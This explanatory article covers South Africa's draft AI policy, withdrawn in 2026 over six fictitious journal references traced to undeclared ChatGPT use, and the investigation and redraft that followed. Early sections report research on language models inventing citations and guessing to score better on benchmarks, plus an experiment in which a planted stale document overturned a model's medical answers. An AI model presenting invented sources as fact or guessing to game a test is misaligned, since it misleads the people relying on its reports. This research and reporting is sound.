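# South Africa's withdrawn AI policy and other government documents with AI-fabricated citations

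## How AI models invent references and how that shows

The reference list in an official document lets readers check the sources behind its claims. In recent years, readers who checked have found several governments citing works that do not exist. South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in April 2026 for this reason. Similar faults surfaced in a second South African policy paper, in the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in the United States, in reports that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for governments in Australia and Canada, and in smaller cases in Europe and Alaska.

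A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that doesn't exist, whether a person or an AI invented it. In these documents, the suspected source is usually a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false output that a model presents as fact. Invented citations are among the easier hallucinations to demonstrate, because the only question is whether the cited work exists.

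### Why a model invents a source

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats. This process does not include checking a catalogue. If someone asks for a source on data protection in public hospitals, the model writes a surname that often occurs near those words, then a plausible year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, and a journal that prints such titles, with volume and page numbers in the usual format. If the work is famous, its full citation appears so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. If the topic is obscure, the model may have little more than the pattern to go on, and it can produce a reference that looks real but cites an article no journal has published.

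A model may invent a reference rather than write that it has no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame on the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore expects 0.2 points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so developers who optimise for test scores end up with a model that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 minus 0.8). The paper proposes changing the scoring of existing tests to penalise wrong answers.

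Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, does deduct points for wrong answers. It also reports how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance, measured as wrong answers divided by all the questions it failed to answer correctly. In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, about 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had the best net score, 67. If the net score is simply right answers minus wrong ones, as the firm's description implies, then about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were partial or missing. It would then have guessed on somewhat more than half of the questions it could not get right. So a model can know a great deal and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. The questions test facts in general,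 though, so the rates do not carry over directly to citations.

AI models invent far fewer citations than they used to, though progress has been uneven. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, tried to find every work it cited, and concluded that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they now rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. The early GPT-4o models did much better than their predecessors, but GPT-5.1 did worse again, inventing 6.57% of its citations. At that rate a document with forty references would contain two or three fakes. Most of the government documents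 date from 2025 and 2026, so the rates for slightly older models are more relevant to them than the rates for the newest.

The wording of a request can also affect whether a model invents references. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and checked the references against scholarly databases. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims with no fake source attached. The sample was small, but the results fit the way models generate references. If an official tells a chatbot to add ten references to a finished text, it can produce ten correctly formatted entries whether or not ten suitable works exist.

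### What search changes

When a chatbot has a search tool, software sends a query to a search engine and pastes the results into the text that the model is continuing. Copying real titles and authors from those results is a much easier prediction than recalling them, so invented works should become rarer.

AI models can still invent references when they have access to search. The model may answer without searching, or the search may find fewer sources than the user wants. Even when the model has the right page, it writes out the reference piece by piece and can get a name or a year wrong.

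Search engines also return references that AI models invented earlier. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang, Stuart and colleagues, 2026), a large audit of scientific papers, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but that other papers already cite. A person or model that searches for such a work will find an entry that seems to confirm it exists.

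Real documents can also mislead AI models. In an experiment in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The researchers supplied the bad document themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it shows how heavily a model can rely on the documents a search returns.

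### Three faults that look alike

The most obvious fault is a fabricated reference. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, described an extreme example in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team checked 30 references in a 2025 paper in a cancer journal and found that 18 were fabricated. Those 18 all suited the paper's narrow surgical topic and carried the names of real specialists.

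Other references point to a real work but get its details wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, gives an example with a real paper's title and the correct venue, but all the listed authors are wrong. The evidence behind such a reference may be sound, but the errors make it harder to find.

A document can also describe a real work correctly but cite it for something it does not support. For instance, a health department might claim that smartphones damage children's sleep and cite a real survey that only counted how many children own one. A catalogue search will not catch this because the work exists, so someone has to read it. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than outright invention and much harder to detect. A reference with either fault is misdescribed rather than fabricated.

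It can be hard to tell a fabricated citation from one that misdescribes a real work. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation with a title resembling that of a preprint (a paper posted without formal publication) he had put online in 2021. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, where the work never appeared, and its DOI, the identifier that should lead to a publication, did not lead to the preprint. This could be called a mangled reference to a real work or an invented reference based on one. Researchers draw the line in different places, so a count of "fake citations" is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds it includes. *Testing Our Foundations* counts its reference with the wrong authors as hallucinated, while Zhao and colleagues set out to count only titles that do not exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing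 Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations at a leading AI conference in which 66% were total fabrications, so the remaining third presumably had some real element.

### How to tell whether AI was responsible

The best evidence that AI invented a reference is an admission by someone in a position to know. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* mentions a writer who acknowledged that AI had produced more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations in his own book about AI and truth. Topaz similarly reports that he used a chatbot to polish a commentary, knew about hallucination, and checked all the citations, but a journal editor still found a false one that the tool had added. Some admissions are less informative. A minister who blames AI may be repeating what a subordinate supposed, and a supplier may concede that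 it used AI for one chapter while saying nothing about the rest.

A technical trace is the strongest evidence of AI use after an admission. Some AI tools leave fragments of their formatting in the text, like the "oaicite" markers in the "Make America Healthy Again" report. Such traces are hard to explain unless somebody used the tool, but they do not show what that person used it for. A drafter could have asked a chatbot to format a list that already contained the errors.

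Experts usually have to infer AI use from the pattern of faults. Topaz contrasts older human errors, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding from a real article, with the typical AI error, a well-formatted reference to a work that does not exist, with a well-known researcher as author, a fitting topic and a plausible date. In *Testing Our Foundations*, most of the hallucinated references showed more than one of these clues. Several such references in the same list are much stronger evidence of AI use than one. But this is still a judgement about what is likely, and people can invent references too.

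People named in a suspect reference can confirm that they never wrote the cited work, but they usually cannot know how it got into someone else's reference list. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the scholar Sarah S. Richardson learned of a hallucinated citation involving her work because a journal editor wrote to her.

Failing to find a source is even weaker evidence. A ministry may have reorganised its website and broken the link, a typist may have got the title wrong, or the drafter may have copied the reference from another document without opening the work. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one non-existent work, attributed to two real education researchers, and found citations to it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. If those dates are right, an AI chatbot almost certainly did not start that error, because ChatGPT came out in late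 2022. Later authors could have picked it up from Google Scholar, which creates an entry for a work just because other papers cite it. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a deliberately cautious manual check confirmed only 30 of the 464 candidate references as hallucinated.

### How common the problem has become

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in scientific papers in 2025 alone, after a sharp rise that began in mid-2024. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which mostly hold preprints, and PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. Their software looked for a real publication to match each cited title. The preLights summary of the work, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), explains that some references failed this test for innocent reasons even before language models were in wide use,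 so the researchers needed a baseline for ordinary error. They then used a regression to estimate how far the failure rate had risen since.

The figure of 146,932 is a statistical estimate, not a count of individually inspected fakes. Zhao and colleagues call it conservative, but the main text gives no margin of error. They say the software may miss invented references in papers from niche venues or in heavily mathematical papers, and may wrongly count some references as fake when a model gave a real title with the wrong details.

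The evidence that AI caused the overall rise in bad references is fairly strong. The timing fits, and the rates were higher in fields with more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields) and in papers whose language showed stronger signs of it. This evidence doesn't establish what caused the bad references in a particular paper. The increase came mainly from papers with a small share of bad references rather than from a few papers full of them, so the problem is easy to overlook when reading a single reference list.

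Topaz's audit for *The Lancet* covered a similar number of papers, all from PubMed Central, but found far fewer fabricated references. Tay's summary for a university library puts the total at 4,046 in 2,810 papers. The totals differ partly because Topaz's team searched one collection instead of four and counted references it had identified one by one, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an overall excess. Topaz's audit also found a rise. About 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the rate had risen to 1 in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was 1 in 277. Topaz told 林 that the study established the problem but not its cause, and that commercial paper-writing services and changes in indexing and peer review had also pushed the rate up. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*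 (2026), Topaz said the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

Zhao and colleagues expect the same kind of error to be more common in government reports than in science, and harder to detect, because government documents lack the indexes and layers of review that scientific papers have. That is plausible, but they measured it only in science. The evidence on governments comes from individual documents whose references somebody decided to look up.

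## South Africa's draft AI policy: publication, discovery and withdrawal

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on a national AI policy in 2024. It published a framework that August, received 32 submissions on it, and released a full draft for public comment in April 2026. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list included works that did not exist.

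### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) ran to 86 pages and covered a wide range of topics, from school curricula and supercomputers to translation between the country's 12 official languages. Its most concrete proposal was to create seven new bodies. A National AI Commission would coordinate policy, an AI Regulatory Authority would audit and certify systems, and an AI Ethics Board would deal with bias, privacy and fairness. An ombudsperson would hear challenges to automated decisions. An insurance "superfund", modelled on the state fund that compensates road accident victims, would pay people harmed by AI where liability was hard to determine. The other two were a National AI Safety Institute and a centre that would use AI to monitor public services.

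The department also wanted stricter rules for riskier AI systems, much as in the European Union's AI Act. Institutions that used AI would have to name an official or body responsible for it, and people would have to oversee critical decisions, especially those involving generative AI.

The draft had no legal force. Malatsi published it under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which gives the president and Cabinet the power to develop and implement national policy. Such a policy can guide later laws and regulations but does not itself create duties for companies or citizens, and a draft for comment commits the government to even less. In an explanatory note, the department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) told its clients to read it as a first step towards legislation. Another firm, Bowmans, in *South Africa* (2026), still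 advised businesses to start reviewing their AI governance and contracts, because the draft showed the government's current thinking.

Critics had attacked the draft's substance before anyone publicly questioned its references. In an open letter reported by the news site TechCentral, the technology investor Stafford Masie argued that the government was planning a sprawling set of institutions before it had put any money into computing infrastructure.

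### Publication and discovery

Cabinet approved the draft for publication on 25 March 2026, in a decision it combined with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and it appeared the next day as Notice 3880 in Government Gazette 54477. Officials, the minister and Cabinet had all had the chance to look at the reference list before publication. The public had until 10 June to comment.

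Article One, a South African group that promotes public participation in government, wrote to Malatsi in the week of 20 April to ask for more time to comment. Its director, Tyronne McCrindle, writes in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that a few days later someone he does not name told him about a fictitious journal in the reference list. He looked more closely and found six references that seemed fabricated. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension, he wrote again, on 24 April, and listed the six references.

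These citations all look like references to ordinary journal articles. MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) reproduces them from the letter, and they match the entries in the gazetted draft.

| Entry | Title | Listed authors | Listed journal, issue and pages | Who found it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa | Babatunde and Mnguni (2023) | *AI Policy Journal*, 2(3), 143–156 | Article One |
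| 9 | Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability | Burman and Sewpersadh (2022) | *South African Journal of Philosophy*, 41(2), 207–217 | Article One and the journal's editor |
| 10 | Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa | Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh (2022) | *AI & Society*, 37(4), 565–583 | Article One and the journal's editor |
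| 19 | Accountability and Transparency in African AI Policies: Lessons from South Africa | Etale and Naidoo (2021) | *African Journal of Public Affairs*, 9(1), 39–52 | Article One |
| 22 | AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI | Fourie and Botha (2021) | *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development*, 13(5), 677–688 | Article One |
| 56 | The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa | Smith and Mahomed (2021) | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 18(3), 313–329 | Article One and the journal's editor |

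The news site News24 published its own investigation on 25 April. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, the editors of the journals listed for entries 9, 10 and 56 told News24 that they had not published the articles. An editor's denial is better evidence than a failed search, because an editor can check the journal's records. News24 also quoted experts who thought an AI model had probably hallucinated the references.

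There is less public evidence on the other three. *AI Policy Journal* is probably the fictitious journal that McCrindle heard about, since the other five entries name real journals. The evidence on entries 19 and 22 is Article One's check and, less directly, Malatsi's later confirmation that the list contained "various fictitious sources", though he did not say how many or which ones.

### What the rest of the list shows

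Six of the 67 entries in the reference list, or 9%, were fictitious. Of the 67, 28 are submissions from companies, public bodies and individuals on the 2024 framework, and many others are press articles or reports by governments and international organisations. That leaves about two dozen academic works, of which roughly a quarter were fictitious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of fictitious academic references at "at least 10%", which is far too low for the academic works and a little high for the whole list.

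Every journal article in the list with "South Africa" in its title is one of the six. Most of the other academic works are general introductions to machine learning or technical papers, including one on Nepal's stock market and another on classifying heart scans. Without the six, the list has no peer-reviewed research on AI ethics and regulation in South Africa. This fits the tendency of language models to invent references on obscure topics.

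All six fictitious entries are among the eleven, out of 67, that put the title in quotation marks. None of the six has a link or a DOI, while most of the other academic entries do. Somebody may have added the eleven as a batch, perhaps from a different source than the rest. Entry 33, one of the other five, cites Karr and Smith (2023), on digital rights and AI governance in Africa, in the *Journal of African Law*. Like the fictitious entries, it is a journal article with an exact page range and no link. Article One did not include it among the six, and its formatting does not prove that it is false, but it is an obvious candidate for a further check. The reported count is "at least six", and there may be more.

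Other faults look like ordinary carelessness. Entry 24 treats the first names of Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who co-wrote a well-known textbook, as surnames, listing them as "Yoshua, B." and "Aaron, C.". Entry 27 combines a Human Rights Watch publication and an article from a technology news site into one reference. A footnote cites a 2008 article by the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, but the reference list instead has a 2023 article by him on the same subject. These errors suggest that nobody had compared the list with the footnotes or proofread it closely.

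### Whether the policy relied on the false references

When News24 asked the communications department for evidence that the articles existed, officials replied that they were reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies". They said they needed time to trace the source of the discrepancies because the draft had gone through many versions since 2024. They also said the problem did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction". The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research* quotes the reply.

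The department had a point about the substance, since it could have deleted the six entries from the reference list without changing the text of the policy. None of the draft's 24 footnotes cites any of the six works. Twenty-two of the footnotes are in a few pages that define terms like "machine learning" and "deep learning", and the last is on page 21. From there to the start of the reference list on page 79, the draft has no footnotes, although these pages set out the seven new bodies, the six "pillars" of the policy and nearly every measure the department proposed.

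Daily Maverick (2026) gave a different account. It reported that the drafters had justified their rules for high-risk AI by citing "Müller Schmidt 2024" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, and that false sources affected three pillars and over a third of the policy. But the gazetted draft does not have this reference in its reference list or footnotes, and the pillars cite no sources that could have been false. It is unclear where Daily Maverick got the reference.

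The lack of citations also makes the department's assurance hard to verify. From the reference list alone, nobody outside the department could tell which passages, if any, had drawn on which works, or judge whether the claims held up without the false sources. For example, the draft includes a projection that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030 but gives no source beside it. A more serious possibility was that a model had written parts of the policy as well as the references. In the technology magazine Stuff, a researcher asked the department to disclose which tool its staff had used, who had used it and at what stage, and whether AI had also produced the literature review or the draft's founding values.

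### Withdrawal or correction

Malatsi announced on X on Saturday 25 April that he had asked the department's director-general, its most senior official, to investigate and act against anyone responsible. The dispute that followed was largely between members of the governing coalition. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), which joined the African National Congress (ANC) in a government of national unity in 2024. Khusela Diko, an ANC member who chairs Parliament's committee on communications, told him to withdraw the draft, review it properly "without using ChatGPT this time" and republish it only when he could stand behind it. She accused him of looking for "a scapegoat (or should we say a scape-bot?)". Dean Macpherson, the DA's minister of public works, dismissed her criticism as grandstanding.

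Like Diko, Phumzile van Damme called for the policy to be withdrawn. She had been the DA's shadow communications minister when the party was in opposition, but had since left it. TechCentral reported that she held the department and the ministry responsible and rejected any attempt to blame a junior official. She also warned that the affair could become a global story about the pitfalls of AI, like the report with fabricated citations for which Deloitte had refunded the Australian government. It soon did, and by 28 April Reuters had published *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

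Malatsi withdrew the draft on Sunday 26 April, 16 days after publication. In his statement, published by the government news agency as *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026), he rejected his own department's defence. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue", since it had damaged trust in the draft, and that the department had fallen short of the standard expected of the institution leading the country's digital policy. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", though this was not yet a finding.

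In a television interview summarised by MyBroadband, Malatsi said the department had planned to issue guidelines on the responsible use of AI along with the policy, but had failed to use AI responsibly itself. He said he had reviewed the draft many times and "we missed this". According to TechCentral, he later described withdrawal as the only viable option.

These are mainly arguments about trust. Malatsi's statement did not identify any proposal that depended on a false source, and the footnotes suggest that he would have struggled to find one. The department could have checked the other entries, published a corrected list and extended the deadline, as 45 days of the comment period remained. The check would not have taken long, since the 28 submissions were in its own files and only 33 other entries remained. Article One had asked for something similar. In the letter of 24 April, McCrindle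 argued that the public needed more time to verify the references and scrutinise the whole policy, though he commended the minister's swift action after the draft was withdrawn.

Several South African researchers also wanted to keep the draft. In Currency's *SA's AI policy needs a reboot* (2026), experts including Dirk Brand, a legal consultant and part-time lecturer at Stellenbosch University, said the department should correct and republish it. In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, the AI governance researcher Rachel Adams defended the provisions as substantive and the process behind them as long and consultative. She thought someone had probably used generative AI for drafting or research support without enough verification. In June, the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) (2026) called the withdrawal an opportunity to bring more scientific rigour, expert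 oversight and transparency into the process, but said little about whether the draft should have been corrected instead.

The case for correcting the draft is strong if the false references were added late to a text that people had written and checked. It is much weaker if AI also shaped the text, because a clean reference list would then have made the draft look more reliable than it was. On 26 April, Malatsi did not have the results of an investigation, and his department was still trying to establish how the draft was produced. Withdrawing it was slower but safer, because a quick correction would have required him to vouch for it.

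In a statement, the ANC's parliamentary group called the affair one of the "most alarming failures of ministerial oversight" and complained that the citations had passed through several layers of departmental review unchecked.

The formal withdrawal took longer. Cabinet had approved the draft for publication, and on 5 June the minister in the presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, announced that it had approved the withdrawal. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she said the policy was being withdrawn so that it could be reworked to achieve its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. She did not mention the references in the remarks SAnews quoted.

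Malatsi's notice appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June. It withdrew the draft "in its entirety effective from the date of publication", according to the technology news site ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). That probably means the date of the new notice, in which case the draft formally stood for 63 days, until two days after its comment deadline. By September the target for a redraft had slipped to March 2027, according to Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

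## South Africa's draft AI policy: the explanation to Parliament and the redraft

When Malatsi withdrew the draft, the government had not explained how six fictitious references got into it. Most of the public evidence on this comes from a hearing of Parliament's communications committee on 26 May 2026, where the minister and his officials told MPs about a document from Chile and undeclared use of ChatGPT. They also presented a plan for a new draft.

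### Before the hearing

In an early radio interview, Malatsi suggested that the drafters had let the department down. EWN's *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible* quotes him as saying there was "a feeling of being misled". The department had assumed that the drafters would act with professional integrity. He also conceded that its own vigilance had been "insufficient".

*Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported that the minister wrote to the committee on 28 April and offered to explain the affair once the department had finished its internal investigation. The ANC's MPs wanted him to appear as soon as possible. They asked for a full account of the internal review and of which officials were responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

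By 30 April the department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which removed them from duty during the investigation without a finding of guilt. It did not name them. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) quotes a department statement that "the irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the document. Four days earlier, Malatsi had said only that AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation.

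The investigation was still running when the committee met, so officials could decline to answer some of the most important questions.

### How the references passed every stage

The draft went through several reviews before publication. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), it was certified under the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, which the government uses to weigh the likely effects of a proposed policy. ITWeb reported that a deputy director-general told MPs all five government clusters, the groups in which departments coordinate their work, had agreed that the draft should go to Cabinet. Cabinet then approved it, and Malatsi signed the notice for the Government Gazette.

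None of these steps seems to have included a reference check, which is not very surprising for the later ones. Someone assessing a policy's impact asks what it would cost and whom it would affect, and a minister from another department mainly looks for conflicts with that department's work. Both would probably assume that the drafters had looked up their sources.

Malatsi's office was closer to the drafting. At the GovTech conference in September, he said that "we were very, very robust in the feedback to the department" from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But he also said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", in remarks that Whitehead reported the same month. He had already admitted at the hearing that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference".

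His defence was that nobody had warned him. ITWeb quotes him as telling MPs that there had been no "red flags" about undeclared AI use, and that the drafters had not marked any references as unverified, as they sometimes do in a draft. This is a weak defence, because drafters who trusted the references would have had no reason to flag them.

Malatsi also told MPs that the department had not noticed the problem until News24 exposed it. But Article One had sent his office a list of the six references on 24 April, the day before News24 published its story.

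### The Chilean document and ChatGPT

The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the fullest report of the hearing, quotes her as calling it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references". By her account, officials had received the document, translated it from Spanish into English and used it as background for the draft. Diko, the committee's chair, asked whether the fictitious references in South Africa's policy had come from the Chilean document. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said the question was part of the investigation.

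She also told MPs that the two suspended officials had since acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft. They had not declared this while working on the draft.

The officials seem unlikely to have simply copied the six references from a Chilean document. All six titles mention South Africa, and three of the listed journals have "African" in their names. A Chilean author writing about AI policy would have little reason to cite six articles on South Africa. They could have done so if the document compared several countries, and an AI model may have invented the references before the officials received it. But Jordan-Dyani described it only as a document from Chile, and the department does not appear to have published it.

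The two accounts are easier to reconcile if ChatGPT did more than polish sentences. For example, an official could have pasted in the Chilean text and asked for a version adapted to South Africa. ChatGPT might then have turned a reference about Chile into a similar one about South Africa, with local surnames and a suitable journal, whether or not such an article existed. The references would then have come loosely from the Chilean document, but ChatGPT would have made them fictitious. This is speculation, and the published accounts of the hearing do not mention which tool the officials used for the translation.

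The six references may also have had nothing to do with the Chilean document. Somebody may have asked ChatGPT to add academic sources on South Africa to a list that had almost none. Or the model may have added them unasked, as happened to Topaz when he used a chatbot to polish his commentary, though it is easier to explain one stray citation this way than six.

The minister described a wider use of AI than his director-general did. TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026) reports that he said staff had failed to disclose their use of AI "in the formulation of the policy", especially in its references. Formulating a policy normally means much more than editing one. Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC MP, asked whether the department had used AI at any stage of the policy's development, and whether anyone had overseen it. In the reply that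 ITWeb quotes, Malatsi repeated that he had seen no warning signs and referred to the investigation.

The evidence of AI use is much stronger than it was in April, because the officials have admitted it. But the admission is second-hand and covers only editing. It does not establish whether AI wrote any of the policy or whether ChatGPT invented the references, though that remains the most likely explanation for them.

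The department could probably answer much of this from its own files. Comparing the draft's many versions would show when the six entries first appeared and whether they were added together, as their shared formatting suggests. Any surviving ChatGPT histories would show what the officials asked the model to do.

### Who was responsible

According to ITWeb, MPs complained that the department's presentation was too short and dealt mostly with remedies instead of what had happened. They also worried that the department was using the two suspended officials as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight. Moonstone reports that MPs kept bringing up how many stages the document had passed through.

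Malatsi accepted part of this criticism, saying that "we have both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He said staff should have disclosed their use of AI, but the department should also have had a way to catch the problem if they did not. Jordan-Dyani said the aim was accountability, and denied that the department was looking for scapegoats or wanted a "punitive process".

The failure of the system is easier to establish than the fault of the two officials, because it does not depend on where the references came from or what the officials knew. The minister has admitted that he and his staff did not check the references, and the department's procedures did not catch them. Malatsi described the missing safeguard as "AI authentication and verification systems", which makes it sound more technical than it was. Someone could have searched online for the six articles, which would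 have worked whether AI or a person had invented them.

The case against the officials depends on facts that the department has not published. Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani both said the problem was using AI without disclosing it and failing to verify the sources, and that using AI was not misconduct in itself. Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the opposition uMkhonto weSizwe party, asked what guidelines the department had for AI use. The department was still developing its internal framework for responsible use after the affair. If no earlier rule required staff to declare AI use, it would be hard to discipline them for not declaring it. Failing to check sources is a better ground for discipline, but it applies to more people than the two who were suspended.

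Jordan-Dyani said the department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which she expected to begin within weeks. The department intended to finish the process within 60 days, or by late July if counted from the committee meeting. She promised to update the committee afterwards. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published outcome for the two officials or for the investigation into the Chilean document.

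### The expert panel

Malatsi had appointed a panel of seven experts on 14 May, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026). Its chair is Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher who directs the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. The other members are:

- Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria
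- Alison Gillwald, a digital policy researcher at Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town
- Heather Irvine, who co-heads the technology practice at the law firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, who heads the cybersecurity centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- Lufuno Tshikalange, a lawyer who specialises in cyber law

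The panel's members work without pay, and the department covers only costs like travel and venues. They had to declare conflicts of interest. Some MPs questioned how Malatsi had chosen them and asked why he had not held a larger meeting with many interested groups. He answered that the panel was a manageable size, covered a range of skills and would not replace consultation with others.

The panel advises the minister but does not write the policy. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists its tasks. The panel assesses whether the positions in the withdrawn draft are sound and supported by enough evidence, and identifies sections that the department should revise, expand or remove. It also answers specific questions from the minister in writing. Once the department finishes the new draft, the panel gives a final opinion on whether the text reflects its advice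 and whether serious concerns remain.

The panel's terms of reference also include recommending "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations". None of the draft's footnotes cited the six works, so it is unclear which claims the replacements would support. Finding real articles that agree with a policy the department has already written would correct the reference list, but that alone would not show that the policy is based on evidence. The panel's power to recommend removing whole positions is more useful, because the panel can use it when a proposal has too little evidence.

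Malatsi wanted the panel to authenticate all 67 references, The Citizen reported. At the same hearing he said that AI hallucinations accounted for "up to a maximum of six". His request suggests that the department was not yet sure of the other 61.

He also said that much of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested" before the fabricated references became known. This was true only in a limited sense, because the public had had the draft for about two weeks by then and Masie had already criticized the number of new institutions it proposed.

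MPs asked whether the appointment of outside experts meant that the government lacked the ability to lead policy on AI. Malatsi acknowledged that it did not have that ability, saying, "The truth of the matter is we don't." He hoped that departmental staff, who are still responsible for writing the new draft, would learn from the panel.

### The timetable slips

Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported the timetable that Jeanette Morwane, a senior official in the department, presented to the committee. The panel would settle in during June, review the old draft in July and consolidate its recommendations in August. The department would finish the new draft by the end of September. The panel would review it a final time in October before it went to Cabinet and then to the public in January 2027. Malatsi hoped to have a finished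 policy by the end of the financial year on 31 March.

By the autumn, 31 March had become the deadline for getting the new draft to Cabinet. Van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026) reported that public comment would start only after that. The January and March targets are for different stages, so the delay is longer than the two months between them.

| Stage | Plan in May 2026 | Plan in late October 2026 |
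|---|---|---|
| Work on the new draft | Final panel review in October 2026 | Team's deadline of 30 November 2026 |
| Cabinet considers the draft | November to December 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment begins | January 2027 | After Cabinet approval, not before March 2027 |
| Final policy | By 31 March 2027 | Probably after March 2027 |

Malatsi had warned in May that the dates depended on Cabinet's processes and on the rules for publishing draft policies. Even without the delay, a final policy by 31 March was unlikely. The April draft had a comment period of about 60 days. If the department had published a new draft in January and allowed the same period, it would have had at most a month to read the submissions, revise the text and return to Cabinet.

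The government does not intend to publish the redraft before Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). Parliament has seen little of it either. In November, officials working on the redraft told the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs about it. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which, unlike the policy, could be binding (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*).

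Outsiders caught the false references in April only because the government had published the reference list. Under the current plan, they will again see the list only after Cabinet approval. Until then, the panel is the main independent check on the new draft. Rosman was still chairing the panel in early December, when he discussed the redraft in an interview for TechCentral's *TCS* (2026).

### What the delay has cost

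The clearest effect of the withdrawal is a delay of about a year, if the department keeps to its new timetable. Cabinet approved the first draft for publication in March 2026, and the department now hopes to bring the second to Cabinet by March 2027. In May, when the department was still aiming for January, TechAfrica News had already estimated the delay at more than a year.

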